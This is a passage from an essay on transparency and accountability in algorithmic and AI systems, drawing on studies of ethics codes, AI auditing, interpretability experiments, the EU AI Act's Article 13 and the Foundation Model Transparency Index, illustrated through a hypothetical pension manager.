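In the year of the revision, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill of North Carolina State University tested whether codes of ethics change what people do. NC State's *Code of Ethics Doesn’t Influence Decisions of Software Developers* describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 105 American software developers with at least five years' experience and 63 graduate students in software engineering. Half of the participants saw the ACM code, and the other half read only that ethics is important. Everyone then said how they would respond to 11 written scenarios, most of them drawn from real questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers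 ask one another for help. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

This is fairly good evidence that showing someone a code shortly before a decision does little, but weaker evidence that codes are useless. With about 84 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and the comparison group had also received a reminder about ethics. The participants had not helped to write the code, and they faced no manager or penalty. The experiment did not test the bottom-up codes that the modelers wanted or codes that employers enforce, either of which might work better.

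Other research suggests that guidelines alone are unlikely to have a large effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several further studies to support the view that guidelines by themselves do not affect professionals' decisions. It also mentions two obstacles in software development: some companies disregard professional ethics, and developers lack tools for putting ethical principles into practice.

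The employer may be the larger obstacle. Bednar and colleagues cite Berenbach and Broy, who showed how organizational constraints stop engineers from following the ACM code of ethics, for instance when they have to deliver an incomplete product to meet a deadline. Bednar and colleagues also interviewed four senior engineers and two heads of academic software groups, and found that they often lacked a sense of responsibility, control and autonomy over privacy. The sample is small and the interviews concerned privacy rather than transparency, but a modeler in that position could know the code of ethics well and still deliver Rosemary's system without the data on earlier crashes.

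## How the work bears on AI accountability, 2019 to 2026

Fleischmann applied the argument for transparency to research on artificial intelligence. In 2021, while a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and a candidate for the board of the Association for Information Science and Technology, he said his research on algorithmic transparency began with the 2005 article with Wallace. By then he was founding chair of Good Systems, an eight-year university program on ethical AI that began in 2019. He handed over the post in September 2026. In his farewell letter, published in Good Systems' *Changing of the Chairs* (2026), he wrote that the program's six core teams had all concluded that society shapes the effects of AI systems as much as technology does.

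A few days earlier, in the Good Systems interview *'We Chose the Right Problem'* (2026), he said that designers should first talk to the people they are designing for and find out what those people value as well as what they need. He reasoned that people probably won't adopt a technology that meets their needs in a way that goes against their values. That is a good reason for a company to consult people who can refuse a product, but a weak one for consulting workers who must use whatever their employer provides.

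Fleischmann said that an algorithm directs gig workers through their deliveries in real time, often in ways "entirely opaque to the workers themselves." These workers probably have less freedom than Rosemary, the pension manager in the 2005 scenario, who could reject her system's recommendation. They also both use the algorithm and are affected by it, two roles that the 2005 article kept separate.

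One Good Systems project, which set out to build AI into hand tools for the skilled trades, tries to give workers more control. The team learned from research with users how important it was for workers to own and control their data. In logistics, Fleischmann said, many workers have to carry smartphones that track even the length of their bathroom breaks. Because employers usually supply the tools as well, the team now favors an attachment that a worker can own. The worker is then both user and client, so the interests of the two cannot conflict. This solution would not work for Rosemary, who could not realistically supply her own investment system at work.

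### Interviews with AI auditors

The closest successor to the modeler interviews is *"Something Fast and Cheap" or "A Core Element of Building Trust"?* (Lassiter and Fleischmann, 2024), which examined how AI auditing professionals think about trust in AI. Tina Lassiter is a former technology lawyer, and according to UT Austin iSchool's *Tina Lassiter*, Fleischmann advised her doctoral work. The two phrases in the title suggest how widely views of an audit can differ. If an audit is fast and cheap, users may trust a system more than they should.

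Lassiter first planned to study users. The grant summary in Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *2022–2023 CFP* describes a project on AI hiring tools in which job applicants, employees, recruiters and managers would say how they felt about different kinds of audit and which parts of an audit affected their trust. The published study covered the professionals instead. The 2009 article likewise quoted no users, though it quoted modelers on what users wanted. Lassiter has continued to work on auditing, and according to Weizenbaum Institute's *Tina Lassiter, PhD*, in May 2026 she completed a dissertation comparing Canada, Germany, Singapore and the United States.

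*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as the characteristics, processes and design features that make an AI system possible to audit. This resembles Fleischmann and Wallace's covenant with transparency, the modeler's duty to build a model so that others can check it. However, Fleischmann and Wallace wanted clients and users to be able to check the model, while an auditable system may be clear only to an expert with special access.

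Schiff et al. (2024) interviewed 34 people who work in AI ethics auditing and found that audits tend not to report externally or involve outside stakeholders. The audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, and auditors struggled with ambiguous regulations and a shortage of staff and data. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 industry professionals and reported concern about a conflict of interest when companies pay auditors for certification. Rosemary's employer could therefore hold a certificate from an auditor paid by the system's vendor, and she might never see the report behind it.

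These auditing studies parallel Fleischmann and Wallace's work, but their similar questions do not show that they derive from the 2005 article, because by the 2020s many people had independent reasons to worry about opaque systems. Two documented uses of the work come from neighboring fields. Tuana took up the covenants in her column on teaching ethics, and Bednar and colleagues drew on the 2010 value conflicts in their study of privacy engineering.

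### What changes when a model is learned

The modelers at the corporate laboratory chose a technique and worked out a structure, so they could usually say what they had assumed. Developers of a large learned model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, instead choose a general architecture, the data, and a score called the training objective. Training improves that score by adjusting up to billions of numbers, called parameters. Nobody writes down the rules that result, and the developers often cannot work them out afterward.

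Durán separates two meanings of opacity. An algorithm can be opaque because it combines so many functions, decisions and data that people can say little about why it behaves as it does. It can also be opaque because of human limits, when no person or group could know which of those elements mattered to a particular output. Better documentation may help with the first problem but does little to solve the second.

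Large learned models also undermine the view, shared by Fleischmann and Wallace and the modelers, that users need a program's logic more than its code. The code that runs such a model can be fairly short and readable, but most of the logic is in the parameters, where even specialists have trouble finding it. If a developer published both the code and the parameters, the model would still be a black box to Rosemary and, to a large extent, to the developer.

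Much of the older advice still applies. Developers can explain in plain English where their data came from, what they trained the model to do, how they tested it and what its known limits are. They can also ask at the start, in the stage Fleischmann and Wallace call problem context, whether the task needs a large learned model. Rosemary enters only a few economic indicators each week, so a small model with visible weights might handle them nearly as well. An opaque model could then serve as a check on the small one, an approach one of the corporate modelers had used.

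The advice to state a model's assumptions about reality and values explicitly works least well for learned models. If developers train a pension system to forecast returns using data from a long rise in the market, the system could come to favor stocks heavily even though nobody chose that preference. The developers could give a complete and honest account of their work without mentioning the preference, because they would not know about it until they tested the finished system on data from a crash. The covenant with values therefore depends much more on testing when a model is learned, because documenting good intentions does not show developers whether they have kept it.

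Another of the 2005 proposals, letting users inspect a model's individual elements, also becomes much less useful, because a single parameter rarely means anything to a user. Explanation tools such as LIME are a partial substitute. LIME fits a simple model to the behavior of a complicated one around a single case. In Durán's example, an algorithm predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME marks the sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu. But the list comes from the simple model, which may be a poor guide to what the complicated one would do with the next patient.

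### Whether transparency helps users catch errors

Fleischmann and Wallace expected Rosemary to judge her system better if she could see how it worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of this idea in preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model's predictions. The models behaved identically, but some used two features of an apartment and others eight, and participants saw either the model's internal weights or a black box.

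Participants who saw a clear model with only two features were better at predicting what it would do, which gives some support to the claim that non-experts can understand a transparent model. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and participants who saw a clear model were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes. The researchers think the likely explanation is information overload, since people who are busy taking in a model's weights may pay less attention to what is odd about the apartment.

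This is a serious problem for one part of the 2005 argument, because it suggests that transparency can make people better at saying how a model works but worse at telling when it has gone wrong. However, the participants were ordinary people recruited online, while Rosemary has ten years' experience of pension funds and had spotted the conflict with her indicators before she wanted to look inside the system. An explanation may be more useful to someone who already suspects an error and knows what to look for, but these experiments did not test that.

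Language models add a further difficulty because they can explain wrong answers fluently. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. People relied more on answers that came with explanations, whether or not the answers were correct. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

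An explanation of this kind supports an answer but need not describe the process that produced it, so the experiment does not directly test transparency as Fleischmann and Wallace defined it. It does show a risk in treating such explanations as transparency. If Rosemary asked a chatbot why she should put 90% of the fund into stocks, its reasons might persuade her without telling her how the system reached that figure. A link to the data behind a claim would probably help her more, since she could check it herself.

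Experienced users seem to do a lot of such checking. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), fifteen researchers thought aloud as they worked with AI tools. Eleven had to keep rebuilding their trust by verifying outputs against their own expertise. Ten limited AI to low-stakes tasks and kept the core scientific work for themselves. The study is small and did not measure whether the checking caught more errors. Its participants were also free to restrict their use of the tools, which a courier under algorithmic management cannot do.

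### Trust in tested reliability

If looking inside a model doesn't reliably help, users might do better to ask how well it has performed. Durán argues for this view over transparency and calls it computational reliabilism. He groups the evidence for an algorithm's reliability into three types: its technical performance, the scientific practices around its use, and the social processes by which a community accepts its results.

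He compares this with a microscope, which a biologist can use well without being able to design a lens. Scientists trust microscopes because their makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate them, because trained observers know what they are looking at, and because a scientific community can accept or reject what those observers report.

The comparison with a microscope supports Durán's case only up to a point. People can use the laws of optics to explain why a microscope works and predict roughly where it will stop working, so somebody understands the instrument even if the biologist does not. Developers of a large learned model have no theory that predicts its errors nearly as well, so they depend more heavily on test results. Durán warns that people can produce high accuracy artificially by selecting the data and adjusting a model's settings. He therefore asks for scientific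 standards and professional integrity as well as good scores. This again raises the question of who checks the developer, which was the reason for the covenant with transparency.

A user also has to know whether the present case is like the test cases. Rosemary could often learn this without seeing any of the system's logic. If its developers said they had tested it only on data from years without a crash, that would be enough to make her cautious.

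Some cases are harder to judge because no two markets are exactly alike. Whether this week resembles the tested ones depends on which features affect the system's output. If it responds mainly to interest rates, two weeks that look very different to Rosemary may be nearly the same for the system's purposes. To tell whether her week resembles the tested ones, she would need to know something about the system's logic, or the system would have to warn her that her figures are unusual. She can do without a full account of the workings, as reliabilism holds, but the developers still owe her information about the limits of their evidence.

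### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

European law now contains roughly this duty. Article 13 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The article thus requires some of what each side of the philosophical dispute wants: output that people can interpret and evidence of how far they can rely on it.

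The Act originally set these rules to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring.

Rosemary would probably get little from Article 13. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not the management of a pension fund's investments. The article also requires the provider to inform only the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under their own authority. In her case that is her employer, which could withhold the instructions from its managers.

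A recruiter who uses an AI tool to rank job applicants is in a better position. Other articles require the employer to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and require the provider to design the system so that those people can understand its limits and disregard its output. This comes close to what Fleischmann and Wallace wanted for users. It does not address the worst outcome in the 2005 scenario, because a recruiter may be entitled to override the tool and still fear blame if it turns out to have been right.

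### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about the large general models that many other AI products depend on. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found an average score of about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages are not fully comparable because the researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each and disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

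Scores depend partly on how willing a company is to take part. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers thirteen companies. Seven, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six. The companies have since replaced some of the models assessed, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so the scores are a better guide to companies' habits than to the systems people use now.

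Companies that sell mainly to other businesses are considerably more open. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four such companies earned on average around five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models. IBM's very high score must account for some of the gap, since the group has only four companies. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if developers explain themselves mostly to customers who can insist on it, which the 2005 article would call clients.

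If Rosemary's employer bought a system built on one of these models, she could look up the developer's score and learn whether the company had disclosed its data and known risks. A low score would give her reason to press her employer for better evidence. Even a score of 95 would not show her why the system recommended putting 90% of the fund in stocks, because the index measures what a company has published about its model, and her question is about one recommendation in one week.
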